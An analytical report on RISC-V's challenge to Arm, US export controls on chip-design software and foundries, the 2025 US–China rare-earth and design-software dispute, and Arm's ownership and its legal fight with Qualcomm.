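RISC-V reached 25% "market penetration" in 2025, according to RISC-V International's *NewElectronics* (2025), which cites the consultancy SHD Group. SHD counts any chip that contains a RISC-V core, so the figure doesn't mean that RISC-V has taken a quarter of the processor market. When Nvidia disclosed that all its graphics chips contained RISC-V controllers, SHD added Nvidia's graphics revenue to its model. Those controllers had replaced Nvidia's own Falcon cores, not Arm cores, and the main processor beside the graphics chip may well be Arm-based.

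The table shows how SHD divides the revenue from chips containing RISC-V, as reported in RISC-V International's *Behind The Scenes of SHD Group’s 2026 RISC-V Market Forecast* (2026).

| Segment | Share of revenue, 2026 | Share of revenue, 2031 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | 72.6% | 55.0% |
| Consumer devices | 17.5% | 25.5% |
| Networking | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Automotive | 2.2% | 3.9% |
| Industrial and other | 3.0% | 7.7% |

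Computers rank first by revenue even though very few have a RISC-V main processor. This is because SHD counts the full price of an expensive AI chip even when the RISC-V part is a controller worth a tiny fraction of that price. SHD expects AI accelerators to make up a quarter of the 35.9 billion RISC-V chips shipped in 2031 but about 70% of the revenue.

Shipments of Arm-based chips and forecast sales of RISC-V core designs are better guides to how far RISC-V threatens Arm. Arm's customers shipped more than 10 billion Arm-based chips in a single quarter, according to AlphaSense's *ARM Holdings PLC Earnings*, a summary for investors. At that rate, annual shipments of Arm-based chips already exceed SHD's forecast for RISC-V chips in 2031. SHD also forecasts that sales of RISC-V core designs will reach only about $1.9 billion by then, less than half of Arm's revenue in the year to March 2026.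 The sales forecast excludes cores that companies design for their own use, which could be a large omission if the biggest chip firms design their own.

RISC-V threatens Arm more directly in cars than the table suggests. Infineon, the leading maker of automotive chips, announced in March 2025 that its future car microcontrollers would all use RISC-V. Arm told investors that many of its customers were major supporters of RISC-V and that some had announced a joint venture in August 2023, initially for the car industry. It warned that such partners could pool resources and develop competing technology faster. Flaherty identified the venture as Quintauris, whose members include Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics, Nordic Semiconductor and Qualcomm.

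### The fastest cores

Alibaba introduced its fastest RISC-V core, the XuanTie C950, in March 2026. It scores at least 22 points per gigahertz on SPECint2006, a set of programs that tests a processor's speed on everyday integer work. At 3.2 GHz that comes to about 70 points, which Alibaba called a record for RISC-V and three times the speed of its C920 core, according to CNX Software's *Alibaba XuanTie C950* (2026). The North American company Tenstorrent advertises the same 22 points per gigahertz for its Ascalon core, so China has no obvious lead over other RISC-V designers.

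Arm's best cores are still well ahead of their RISC-V rivals. Sharwood (2026) placed Alibaba's C950 close to Apple's M1, an Arm-based processor from 2020, and thought it looked years behind Western chips. Arm's Cortex-X925, used in Nvidia's GB10 chip, matched the fastest desktop cores from AMD and Intel on SPEC's integer and floating-point tests, according to PC Gamer's account of measurements by the website Chips and Cheese. An exact comparison is difficult because Alibaba quotes SPEC's 2006 test, which SPEC retired in 2018.

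The RISC-V chips that people can buy are further behind Arm than the newest RISC-V designs are. In August 2025 the fastest widely available RISC-V core was the C920v2 in Sophgo's 64-core SG2044 server processor, according to *Is RISC-V ready for High Performance Computing?* (2025), which compared single cores on five scientific programs. *Toward Open ISA Supercomputing* (2026) tested the whole processor against an Intel Xeon and Nvidia's Arm-based Grace, and found the SG2044 8 to 15 times slower on standard scientific workloads. Part of the gap comes from having fewer cores, since the Grace module has 144.

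A large processor built from C950 cores could close much of that gap. But Alibaba designed the core for a 5-nanometre process, and Chinese chip designers face the same shortage of advanced manufacturing as Huawei. Two new Chinese server chips, SpacemiT's V100 and StarFive's Lion Rock, use a much older 12-nanometre process.

### Software on servers and phones

Server software for RISC-V has improved a good deal. ServerNews' *46 ядер RISC-V и 8 каналов DDR5* reports that SpacemiT's 46-core V100 supports Ubuntu, Debian, Fedora and two Chinese Linux systems, as well as widely used databases such as MySQL and PostgreSQL. In 2026 RISC-V International released a server standard that lets the same operating system start on machines from different makers. TMTPost's *一步一个脚印，RISC-V落地生根* described this as removing the main standards obstacle to the data-centre market. Nvidia is also adapting CUDA, its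 software for running calculations on its graphics chips, so that a RISC-V processor can direct those chips. Nvidia's Frans Sijstermans said the company would not have considered this without RVA23.

Much software has yet to be adapted to RISC-V. A RISC-V working group estimated that the applications already adapted account for about a third of supercomputers' running time. RISE, a group whose founders include Google, Intel, Nvidia and Qualcomm, pays contractors to adapt important open-source software, but it has spent only about €2 million since 2023, compared with Arm's operating costs of $4.1 billion in the year to March 2026. RISE's members contribute much more through the work of their own engineers.

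Server customers also have to trust RISC-V chips. Jiang Yahan, who works in the AI industry in Beijing, said in Global Times' *Chinese chipmakers roll out new RISC-V server CPUs for AI demand* (2026) that customers might reject a technically better chip if adapting and maintaining their software cost too much. The remark is notable because it appeared in a Chinese state newspaper, in an article otherwise enthusiastic about the new processors.

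RISC-V has made almost no progress as the main processor in phones. Google said in 2023 that it would make Android run on RISC-V, but in 2024 it removed RISC-V support from the standard Android kernel it supplies to phone makers, because the technology was changing too quickly to support a single version. RVA23 should help with that. But a phone maker would still need thousands of apps to work at launch, including games and banking apps that contain code compiled for Arm, and developers have no reason to adapt them until people own RISC-V phones.

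### Chinese backing for RISC-V and LoongArch

China accounts for half of all RISC-V shipments, according to *RISC-V Pivots from Academia to Industrial Heavyweight* (Valerio, 2026). Xataka's *China quiere usar RISC-V para escapar de Arm/x86* reports that the Chinese government has set up a consortium of companies and research institutes to develop RISC-V chips, and that Tencent, Alibaba and the Chinese Academy of Sciences are working on processors.

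State support has produced usable RISC-V cores, which the specification itself does not include. The Chinese Academy of Sciences leads the development of Xiangshan, a family of open-source cores. SpacemiT put six Xiangshan cores in its V100 chip alongside 40 of its own. A Chinese chip company can therefore start with a free core as well as a free instruction set, though it still has to test the finished processor and find a factory to make it.

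China also has its own instruction set, LoongArch. Loongson, a company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, introduced it in 2021 after years of building processors based on MIPS. No foreign company or association has a say in its development, which makes it safer from outside pressure than RISC-V. But Loongson and its Chinese partners have to adapt most of the software themselves, whereas Alibaba benefits from work on RISC-V by Google, Nvidia and Qualcomm. LoongArch suits government offices and state companies best, because they can insist on a domestic processor and often need only a limited range of programs. It is more useful to China as a fallback in case foreign technology is cut off than as a replacement for Arm in phones sold around the world.

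RISC-V could lose the advantage of shared software if Chinese companies developed it in their own direction. According to Gasgoo's *RISC-V, How to Define Standards?* (2026), Xia Xianzhao, a Chinese expert on car chips, warned that extensions and programming tools would diverge without agreed limits. Alibaba vice-president Qi Xiaoning maintains that companies worldwide are still building one ecosystem, Shen reports in *World working together ‘as one ecosystem’ on RISC-V chip research* (2026). Alibaba's own C950 follows RVA23, and the company contributed its compiler work to the standard open-source projects, but the chip's instructions for the matrix arithmetic used in AI are proprietary. RISC-V International's members were still considering three approaches to matrix instructions at the start of 2026, so Alibaba had no finished standard to follow.

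### Why export law hardly reaches RISC-V

American export controls generally exempt technology that its owner has published for anyone to use, and British controls similarly exempt technology in the public domain. A Chinese engineer can download the RISC-V specification for free, so no exporter has to send it and there is no licence for a government to refuse.

RISC-V International's Swiss address adds less protection from American export controls than people often suppose. Judy, a state politician, wrote in a July 2026 opinion piece, *Washington’s chip reckoning affects Indiana, too*, that the association left Delaware for Switzerland expressly to escape those controls. RISC-V International says that no single country, company, government or event prompted the March 2020 move. Whatever the reason, the specification would have been exempt in Delaware too. American engineers also remain subject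 to American law, so Washington could still restrict their work with Chinese colleagues.

Export law does cover unpublished cores. A British company would need a licence to export a proprietary RISC-V core above the performance limit, as Arm does for its Neoverse V series. A government can therefore withhold the best Western RISC-V cores from China, but not Xiangshan or anything that Alibaba designs in China.

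### Attempts in Congress to restrict it

In October 2023 several senior members of the US Congress called for controls on American work on RISC-V. Senator Marco Rubio said China was using RISC-V to dodge sanctions. Representative Mike Gallagher wanted all Americans and American companies to get an export licence before working on RISC-V with Chinese organisations, according to Asia Financial's *China Exploiting Open Source RISC-V Chip Tech, Warn Senators*. Representative Michael McCaul promised legislation if the Commerce Department did not act. The next month, 18 lawmakers from both parties wrote to the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, asking how she would stop China from dominating the technology (TRT World's *US lawmakers press Biden for plans*). In April 2024 the department replied that it was reviewing the risks.

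Little seems to have come of Gallagher's proposal. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, from December 2026, describes four chip bills, none of which concerns RISC-V. In October 2026 the American processor company MIPS confirmed that it was working closely with Chinese companies to develop and standardise RISC-V, work that would have required a licence under the proposal.

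Congress had good reason to hesitate over a licensing rule for RISC-V. The rule would burden Google, Nvidia and Qualcomm, which all use RISC-V, and American engineers would lose influence over a standard that Chinese companies could continue to develop without them. Allied governments are also investing in RISC-V. The EU has put €120 million into a RISC-V supercomputing project, and a £21 million British funding package includes support for a company adopting a RISC-V core with built-in memory protection.

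Judy accepts that "You cannot export-control a specification" and proposes requiring export licences for powerful finished chips instead. He would also bar companies on the Entity List from leading roles in RISC-V International. His licensing proposal would add little to the performance limits on AI chips, which already apply regardless of instruction set. The ban on leading roles might reduce Chinese influence over the standard, but it would not stop companies from using it and would give Chinese members a reason to set up their own.

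### Whether refusals drive customers away from Arm

Most of Arm's customers show little sign of leaving. Arm says more than 22 million software developers work on its technology. Christopher Cytera, writing for CEPA, a policy institute, cited an industry survey suggesting that Amazon, Google and Microsoft chose Arm over RISC-V because Arm's software and tools were more mature and less risky. The companies also found developing their own cores too slow and expensive. Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, expects Arm to have the largest share of data-centre processors by the end of the decade, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

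Arm's growth in data centres also shows that large customers can switch instruction sets. Amazon launched its first Arm server processor in 2018, when x86 dominated the market. The largest cloud companies spent years preparing their software, and Arm's share of their servers then rose sharply within a year. If RISC-V follows the same course, its small share of servers in 2026 will be a poor guide to its share in the 2030s, and Arm could have little warning.

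Export refusals give some customers a reason to prepare to leave Arm, but the evidence that they cause customers to leave is mixed. Alibaba produced the C950 a little over three years after the refusal of the Neoverse V designs became known. But it had introduced its first fast RISC-V core, the XuanTie 910, in 2019, so the refusal can at most have strengthened an existing plan. Huawei's executives have promoted RISC-V as important to China's progress in chips, but Huawei kept using Arm for its main phone processors because its permanent licence allowed it to and its phones needed the existing software.

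Customers also have commercial reasons to seek alternatives to Arm, such as its move into finished chips. Qualcomm has fought Arm in court over licences and is a member of Quintauris, although no government has cut it off from Arm. The growth of RISC-V is therefore not a measure of the damage from export controls.

If Britain barred Arm from licensing its designs to one large Chinese company, Arm would probably lose more than that company's business, because the company's spending on RISC-V software could make it cheaper for Arm's other customers to switch. A company that improves compilers or Linux for RISC-V usually contributes the changes to the shared versions, because maintaining a private copy is expensive. Everyone else can then use them, including Arm's customers in America and Europe. By contrast, when Japan restricted exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea, Soulbrain kept what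 it learned about making the chemical and sold the product itself.

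## The United States and chip-design software

A company that leaves Arm for RISC-V still needs software to design its chip, and for an advanced chip it will almost certainly use Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens EDA. In May 2025 the US government told all three to stop selling to China. It let them resume about six weeks later, after China agreed to release more rare earths. This is the strongest case for design as a source of leverage, because Washington got a concession before restoring supply.

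### Why software is easier to withhold than a core

Arm's customers keep the designs they have received, but most users of design software only rent it. Licences usually last two or three years, and the programs check for a valid key before they run. A customer that can't renew its key can no longer use programs already on its computers. American export controls cover these keys as well as the programs. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the controls, clarified this in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

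Designers also need files that match the software to a particular factory. The foundry supplies these files in a process design kit, which specifies how its transistors behave and how close together the wires can be. The foundry tests each kit with particular versions of the software and revises it as the manufacturing process matures. A designer with an old or illegally copied program could therefore keep working on chips for an established process, but would struggle with a new one.

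Few customers will risk an unproven program for the final checks. The photomasks for one advanced chip cost tens of millions of dollars, and a fault the software misses can make them worthless. That caution helps explain why the three leading firms had more than 70% of the Chinese market in early 2025, according to China's state news agency, Xinhua. Chinese suppliers such as Empyrean had good tools for analogue circuits and display panels, but none could handle every step in designing an advanced processor.

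### Controls before 2025

When the United States put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019, Huawei lost its American design software as well as Arm's support. Nearly four years later, in March 2023, it announced that it and Chinese partners had developed tools for chips of the 14-nanometre generation and older. TSMC was by then making 3-nanometre chips.

In August 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring export licences for software used to design chips with gate-all-around transistors. Wassenaar members had agreed to control this software. Chinese foundries couldn't make such chips, so the rule did little immediate harm. Most Chinese companies could still buy ordinary design software.

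Enforcement of the export controls was patchy. Between 2015 and 2021 Cadence violated them by supplying design tools to a Chinese military university, and employees knew that the customer was using another name. In July 2025 the company agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million.

### The cut-off of May to July 2025

The dispute began with rare earths. On 4 April 2025, in response to new American tariffs, China started requiring export licences for seven of the metals and for magnets containing them. The two governments agreed in Geneva on 12 May to cut tariffs for 90 days, and American officials expected exports of the metals to resume. But China issued licences slowly, and a shortage of magnets forced Ford to close a Chicago factory for a week in May.

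On 23 May the Commerce Department told Cadence by letter that the company needed a licence to supply design software to anyone in China. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May, and Siemens EDA received similar instructions. American law lets the department impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule. The department can withdraw the letter just as quickly, which makes such letters useful in bargaining.

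China provided about 16% of Synopsys's revenue in its 2024 financial year, or nearly $1 billion, and 12% of Cadence's, or about $550 million. Shares in both companies fell by around 10% when the news broke, and Synopsys withdrew its financial forecasts.

Chinese customers could no longer get new licences, updates or technical help. Synopsys told its staff in China to stop sales and take no new orders. Programs with valid keys seem to have kept working, so engineers could continue with most of their current projects. A long ban would have done the most harm to companies planning advanced chips. Xiaomi, for instance, had launched a 3-nanometre phone processor the day before Cadence's letter. TSMC manufactured the processor, which had Arm cores, but Xiaomi would have needed up-to-date software to design a successor.

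Negotiators agreed on the outline of a deal in London on 9 and 10 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on 26 June that the United States would lift its countermeasures once China delivered rare earths. Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets to the United States had already begun to recover, rising from 46 tonnes in May to 353 tonnes in June, according to Chinese customs. On 2 July the department withdrew its letters, and the three firms began restoring access.

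#### What each side gained

The United States and China mostly regained what they had in March. American manufacturers got magnets again, and Chinese chip designers got their software back. China kept its licensing system for rare earths, so it could restrict them again.

The restrictions on design software probably helped to produce the deal, but nobody can say how much, because Washington also lifted restrictions on exports of ethane and of parts for Chinese airliners as part of the same bargain. The United States used the software restrictions to help restore its supply of materials, but the cut-off in materials did damage faster, which favoured China. Car factories were stopping within weeks for lack of magnets, whereas a chip designer with a valid licence could wait for months.

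The two sides had a similar but shorter dispute in October 2025. China announced much wider controls on rare earths on 9 October, and President Trump threatened the next day to restrict exports of "any and all critical software" from 1 November. After he and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, China suspended its new controls for a year, and the threatened software restrictions did not take effect. Trump had also threatened an extra 100% tariff, so the role of software is as hard to separate from other pressures as it was in the first dispute. The threat does suggest that Washington saw software as leverage it could use again.

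#### Lasting costs

Cadence recovered quickly enough to raise its full-year forecast at the end of July, but Synopsys did worse. In September it reported that revenue from its design IP had fallen by about 8% from a year earlier, and its shares lost more than a third of their value in a day. Synopsys blamed export restrictions that had disrupted new chip projects in China, problems at a large foundry customer, and some of its own decisions. Even when a government withdraws restrictions quickly, customers don't necessarily restart the projects they have put off.

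China also had power over Synopsys because the Chinese competition regulator had to approve the company's $35 billion purchase of Ansys, another American software company. The regulator approved the deal on 14 July, 12 days after Washington lifted the ban, with conditions that protected Chinese customers' existing contracts.

Chinese software makers gained less than their share prices first suggested. Empyrean's shares jumped when the ban became public, but its revenue grew only about 13% in the first half of 2025, more slowly than in 2024, and its profit fell roughly 90%. In July it abandoned a plan to buy Xpeedic, a Chinese maker of simulation software that would have filled gaps in its product range. Empyrean's 2024 revenue was about $170 million, a small fraction of what Synopsys and Cadence earned in China.

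New competitors kept appearing, including Qiyunfang, a subsidiary of the Chinese toolmaker SiCarrier, which introduced two design programs in October 2025. These were for circuit diagrams and circuit boards, and could not replace the software for laying out an advanced chip. The six-week ban gave customers a reason to test Chinese tools, but it was too short to force them to switch, and much of the urgency faded when it ended.

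#### The reported controls of September 2026

*US Extends AI Export Controls to Chip Design Software* (Hart, 2026) reported on 17 September that Washington had quietly extended its controls to design tools that week. The article names no regulation, company letter or official, and most of it describes measures from 2022 and 2023. Two months later, neither the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) nor the summary of the rule it announced mentioned such a step. The department can act by private letter, so the omission doesn't settle the matter, but when it sent such letters in May 2025, the software companies told investors within days. Without a similar disclosure, the September report is best treated as unconfirmed.

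### Control over designers at the foundry

The US government can also control chip design by deciding whose chips a foundry may make. Nearly every advanced chip falls under the foreign direct product rule, so the US government can tell TSMC how to treat a Chinese customer's order.

Foundries had trouble following the earlier rules because they could not always tell what they were making. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explained that a contract may bar a foundry from examining a customer's design file, and that even if the foundry could examine it, the file might not reveal the finished chip's performance. A customer could also have the chip packaged elsewhere with other parts that put it over the limit. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese chip designer Sophgo after a chip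 matching one it had made for Sophgo was found in a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

The bureau's answer, in January 2025, was to make foundries assume the worst. They had to presume that any logic chip (a processor, as opposed to memory) from the 16/14-nanometre generation or later was a controlled AI chip. A foundry could overcome the presumption in three ways:

- The designer was "approved", meaning that American officials had vetted it and put it on a list, or "authorised", a temporary status for companies in Taiwan and mostly allied countries.
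- The foundry packaged the chip itself, outside China, and confirmed that it had too few transistors to be a powerful AI chip.
- A packaging company on another American list confirmed the transistor count.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed the second and third routes to many designers. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), foundries can no longer use them if the designer or its ultimate parent company is in China, in another country on three American lists of security concern, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Controlled AI chips from designers in neither category now need a licence for any destination.

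The effect depends on the company as well as the chip. The table compares a 20-billion-transistor phone processor, made on a 7-nanometre process, with a large AI chip that exceeds the American performance limit.

| Designer | Licence needed for the phone processor because of its designer? | Licence needed for the AI chip because of its designer? |
|---|---|---|
| British company with a British or Japanese parent, authorised | No | No |
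| The same company after its authorisation lapses | No, if the foundry or a listed packager confirms the transistor count | Yes |
| British company with a Chinese parent | Yes | Yes |
| Israeli company that is not approved | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese company | Yes | Yes |

A designer in the last three rows can still get a phone processor cleared if an approved designer vouches for its performance. But few approved designers are likely to take legal responsibility for a competitor's chip.

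TSMC reacted within days. It would stop some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless customers obtained American licences, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). That would leave most Chinese designers with 28- and 40-nanometre processes. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, relaying Nikkei Asia, reported that TSMC had also held shipments for some non-Chinese customers while it checked their status, and that phone and car chips were affected. TSMC had promised to comply with the rules but had not confirmed the wider pause, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). Some of the disruption may end once the checks are complete.

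The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes the change as closing one of three routes Chinese companies still had to advanced computing power, the others being rented data centres and smuggling. Chinese designers can turn to SMIC, but it does not have enough advanced capacity even for Huawei. The United States has thus used a factory in Taiwan to limit what engineers in Shanghai can usefully design, without taking away their software.

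#### Where British designers stand

Britain is one of the countries whose companies can be authorised. A British designer qualifies if it has no ultimate parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo, and if it gives the foundry information about itself and its chips. The foundry passes this information to the US government every quarter.

That status is about to become harder to keep. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave companies until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval. Applicants can count as authorised for 180 days, so a company that applies on the last day could keep the status until about 29 June 2027. After that, a British company without approval would need an American licence before TSMC could ship its AI chips, even to a customer in Britain.

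An American committee decides which companies to approve, based on their ownership, their record of complying with American export controls and their relationships with other companies. The British government has no vote. The first list, in January 2025, named 33 approved designers, of which 26 were American and none had its headquarters in Britain. The closest to a British company was BAE Systems, Inc., the American subsidiary of a British defence company.

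Arm was not on that list either. This matters little for its licensing business, because the rule applies to the company that designs the whole chip, and many of Arm's largest customers are approved. It matters more for the AGI CPU, which makes Arm a chip designer itself. Arm should be eligible for authorisation, because Britain and Japan both qualify, and Meta, the chip's co-developer, was on the first list. A small British AI-chip company is at greater risk, since a delay of a few months in Washington could make it lose its place in TSMC's production schedule.

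### Whether American power comes from design

The British political economist Susan Strange argued that the most important kind of power is often structural power, which she defined as "the power to decide how things shall be done". A state with structural power doesn't have to threaten anyone, because others already work within arrangements it has shaped. She thought information-rich jobs gave a country more of this power than other kinds of production, since they determine what everyone further down the supply chain can make.

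Dylan uses her idea to explain why the Netherlands had so little leverage over the United States. American companies lead in chip design and remain important at other steps, so nearly every product in the supply chain, including ASML's machines, contains something American. In a dispute, the United States can always find another input to restrict, while an ally with one chokepoint soon runs out of options.

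The November rule fits this description closely. It determines which companies may have advanced chips made, and on what terms, in a country that the United States doesn't govern. But the argument conflates two claims. The claim that the United States exercises power through chip design is well supported, while the claim that this power comes from design is more doubtful.

Siemens EDA, one of the world's three leading suppliers of design software, belongs to the German company Siemens. It grew out of Mentor Graphics, an Oregon company that Siemens bought in 2017, and much of its technology is still American. American law applied to that technology regardless of who owned the company, so Siemens EDA obeyed Washington in May 2025, and German ownership gave Germany no leverage.

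Changes in US law have also mattered more than changes in the US position in chip design. In 2019, Washington had to ask the Dutch to stop the EUV sale. By October 2023, it had rewritten its de minimis rule and could demand licences for some of ASML's machines itself, although its position in chip design had hardly changed.

The law can also apply to a chip because of the tools used to make it. If every Chinese company switched to Chinese design software, the United States could still regulate the chips that TSMC made for them, because TSMC would still use tools from Applied Materials and Lam Research. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the November rule kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

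Foreign companies obey these rules largely because of the American market. TSMC earned about 70% of its revenue from North American customers in 2024, so it would risk far more than it gained by defying Washington over a few Chinese orders. China's power over the Ansys merger also came from its market, although China is far behind in design software.

Finance has played a smaller part. The Treasury helped write the November rule, but the rule relies on export licences. Washington didn't need to threaten anyone's access to dollars in either 2025 dispute. Companies know it could do so, which may make them more careful, but there is little direct evidence of this in the chip cases.

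Arm is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that design itself confers power. Its designs are in nearly every smartphone, and Strange would have called its engineers' work rich in information. Yet Britain has no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule and can't tell TSMC whose Arm-based chips to make. Britain's market is also too small to make foreign companies accept such a rule.

Chip-design software gives the United States leverage that other countries would find very hard to escape. A manufacturer trying to get out of reach of American law can replace an American sensor or pump in a few years. To avoid American design software, it would have to persuade someone to design new chips with different tools, then replace almost every advanced chip in its machines.

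## Who owns and controls British chip-design firms

In 2022 the chief executive of Imagination Technologies told MPs on the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee that two of the world's four large design-IP companies, Arm and his own, were based in Britain. Neither had a British owner. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had bought Arm in 2016, and a private equity firm backed by the Chinese state had bought Imagination in 2017. The British government allowed both sales. It has since gained much stronger powers over takeovers, but these do not let it decide whom either company supplies.

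### Arm's sale to SoftBank

SoftBank offered £24.3 billion (about $32 billion) for Arm in July 2016, less than a month after Britain voted to leave the European Union. The price was 43% above Arm's market value, and shareholders accepted it. At the time, ministers could intervene in a takeover only on a few grounds, such as national security and media ownership, and they did not try to intervene in this one. The Chancellor, Philip Hammond, welcomed the sale as a sign that Britain still attracted foreign investors.

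Under the Takeover Code, which governs purchases of British public companies, SoftBank gave binding undertakings to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge and at least double its British workforce within five years. The Takeover Panel could have gone to court to enforce them. But the undertakings gave the government no say over Arm's patents, its licensing or a later sale of the company, and they expired in September 2021. Six months later Arm announced that it would cut up to 15% of its staff, mostly in Britain and the United States.

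### Nvidia's failed bid

In September 2020, while the undertakings still applied, SoftBank agreed to sell Arm to Nvidia for $40 billion. Nvidia competed with many of Arm's customers, and regulators in several places objected or delayed:

- In Britain, the government asked the Competition and Markets Authority in April 2021 to examine national security as well as competition. The authority found serious competition problems, and ministers ordered a full inquiry that November.
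- The European Commission opened its own in-depth investigation in October 2021.
- The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to block the sale in December 2021. It thought the merged company would be able to use Arm to undermine Nvidia's rivals, and would have a reason to, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Who Owns the Machines?* (2026), a think-tank commentary.
- China's competition regulator never approved it.

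Nvidia and SoftBank abandoned the sale of Arm in February 2022, before the British inquiry had finished. Britain might eventually have blocked it, but the American lawsuit was the more immediate obstacle. Regulators feared that a new owner would withhold designs from its competitors, so they plainly thought Arm's owner had power over the industry. They wanted to stop a company from using that power, and none of them proposed giving it to a government.

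Owen (2022) wrote in *Semiconductors in the UK*, a study for the think tank Policy Exchange, that the episode had strengthened a widely held view in Britain that the government should be willing to keep important technology companies under British control. Arm had been Japanese-owned for almost six years when the study was published.

### SoftBank's control since the New York listing

SoftBank sold about a tenth of Arm on Nasdaq in New York in September 2023. Successive British governments had lobbied for a London listing but failed to get even a secondary one. SoftBank still held 86.4% of the shares in June 2026, according to *Arm Holdings plc*, a page on the investor data site Simply Wall St.

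A stake that large gives SoftBank nearly complete control. English company law requires 75% of the votes to change a company's constitution, so SoftBank can change Arm's alone. In its American filing for the year to March 2025, Arm warned other investors that they would have little influence over who sat on the board. SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, sits on Arm's board. In April 2026 Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, also became the part-time head of SoftBank Group International, which manages some of SoftBank's other companies. SoftBank is also one of Arm's five largest customers.

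SoftBank is a private company with its own commercial aims, unlike the state-backed fund that bought the photoresist maker JSR. SoftBank's nationality alone therefore does not give the Japanese government power over Arm. SoftBank's ownership of Arm is a problem for Britain mainly because SoftBank could put Arm's next research centre, or its next generation of patents, in another country.

Arm shows little sign of leaving Britain. It had an average of 9,024 employees in the year to March 2026, 18% more than the year before, and spent $2.93 billion, about 60% of its revenue, on research and development. It told shareholders that a substantial portion of its staff and assets were in Britain and the United States. Arm used 36.4 million kilowatt-hours of electricity in Britain and 34.2 million everywhere else, both up about 25% in a year. Electricity use is only a rough guide to where engineers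 work, because computer rooms use so much of it, but the figures suggest that Arm is expanding in Britain as fast as it is abroad.

Almost all of Arm's customers are outside Britain. A senior Arm executive told MPs in 2022 that the company's 2021 revenue was about $1 billion from Asia, $807 million from North America and $123 million from Europe, with less than 1% of the total coming from Britain. The British government therefore has influence over Arm because the company employs engineers in Britain, but hardly any because of its sales there. The United States has both Arm engineers and Arm customers, so it has influence from both.

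### Arm's dispute with Qualcomm

Arm has itself threatened to cut off a major American customer. In 2021 Qualcomm, the largest maker of phone processors, paid $1.4 billion for Nuvia, a start-up that was designing its own cores under an Arm architecture licence. Qualcomm used Nuvia's work in its Oryon cores for laptops and phones. Arm argued that Nuvia could not transfer its licence without Arm's consent. Arm ended the licence in March 2022 and sued in August, asking a federal court in Delaware to make Qualcomm stop using the designs and destroy them. Qualcomm replied that its own architecture licence covered the designs.

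In October 2024, two months before the trial, Arm gave Qualcomm 60 days' notice that it would cancel Qualcomm's own licence too. Losing the licence would have put most of Qualcomm's chip business at risk, because it had no other instruction set ready for its phone processors. The Foundation for American Innovation called the move a death sentence for one of America's leading chip companies. That may be too strong, since Qualcomm could have sought an emergency court order or agreed to pay more.

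Arm never carried out the threat, and it has lost most of the court rulings since.

| Date | Event | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Jury trial of Arm's lawsuit | Qualcomm's licence covers the disputed designs; no verdict on whether Nuvia broke its contract |
| January 2025 | Arm's decision on the notice | Arm withdraws it |
| September 2025 | Judge's ruling on the same lawsuit | Nuvia did not break its contract; no new trial. Arm appeals |
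| October 2026 | Jury trial of Qualcomm's lawsuit | Arm broke Qualcomm's architecture licence and interfered in its dealings with Meta; Arm wins on four other claims |

In the October 2026 trial, the jury found that Arm had withheld software patches and tools that Qualcomm needed, according to Engadget's *Qualcomm wins lawsuit against Arm but will only receive two bucks*. The jury awarded Qualcomm a dollar for each of its two successful claims, and both companies declared victory.

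The judge's remaining decisions could cost Arm much more. Qualcomm wants to stop paying royalties for five years, which it says the contract allows and Arm calls unenforceable. Asianet Newsable's *Qualcomm, Arm Reportedly Head Back To Court With Billions In Potential Royalties* reported that Qualcomm provided 9% of Arm's revenue in the year to March 2026, which comes to about $440 million. Five years at that rate would be $2.2 billion. The loss might be smaller, because the 9% probably includes licence fees as well as royalties, or larger if Qualcomm sells more chips.

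The judge must also decide whether Arm negotiated in good faith over Armv10, the next version of its architecture. Qualcomm's existing licence runs from 2013 to 2033 and caps the royalty at $1.88 for a processor with five or more cores, according to *Arm'ın Qualcomm'dan istediği lisans ücreti belli oldu*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. Qualcomm's lawyer said that Arm's proposed fees for Armv10 could be up to 15 times what Qualcomm pays now, and 34.5 times between 2034 and 2040. Those multiples of the cap would be about $28 and $65 per processor, although Arm's actual offer is secret. Arm's lawyer replied that the old terms suited the cheap phone chips of 2013 but made little sense for a data-centre processor with 288 cores. In late 2024, Qualcomm offered $250 million up front to settle the matter, and Arm refused.

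Arm could not take back version 9 of its architecture from Qualcomm, even though it had written the contract and could spend heavily on lawyers. But it can ask a very high price for version 10, and Qualcomm has to decide whether to pay, stay on an ageing version or move to RISC-V.

The British government had no part in this dispute. Arm decided to send the notice and later to withdraw it, and an American judge and two American juries decided what Arm's contracts allowed. A British export ban would put Arm in a stronger legal position than its own threat did, because companies can usually refuse to make deliveries that the law forbids.

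#### Competition law

The dispute has also made it harder for Arm to refuse customers. The Straits Times' *Arm Holdings to face US antitrust probe over chip tech* (2026) reported in May that the FTC was investigating whether Arm would deny licences, or offer worse ones, to companies that compete with its new chips. Qualcomm had complained to the European Commission in 2024, and South Korean officials inspected Arm's Seoul offices without notice in 2025. Arm called Qualcomm's allegations baseless and an attempt to gain leverage in a commercial dispute.

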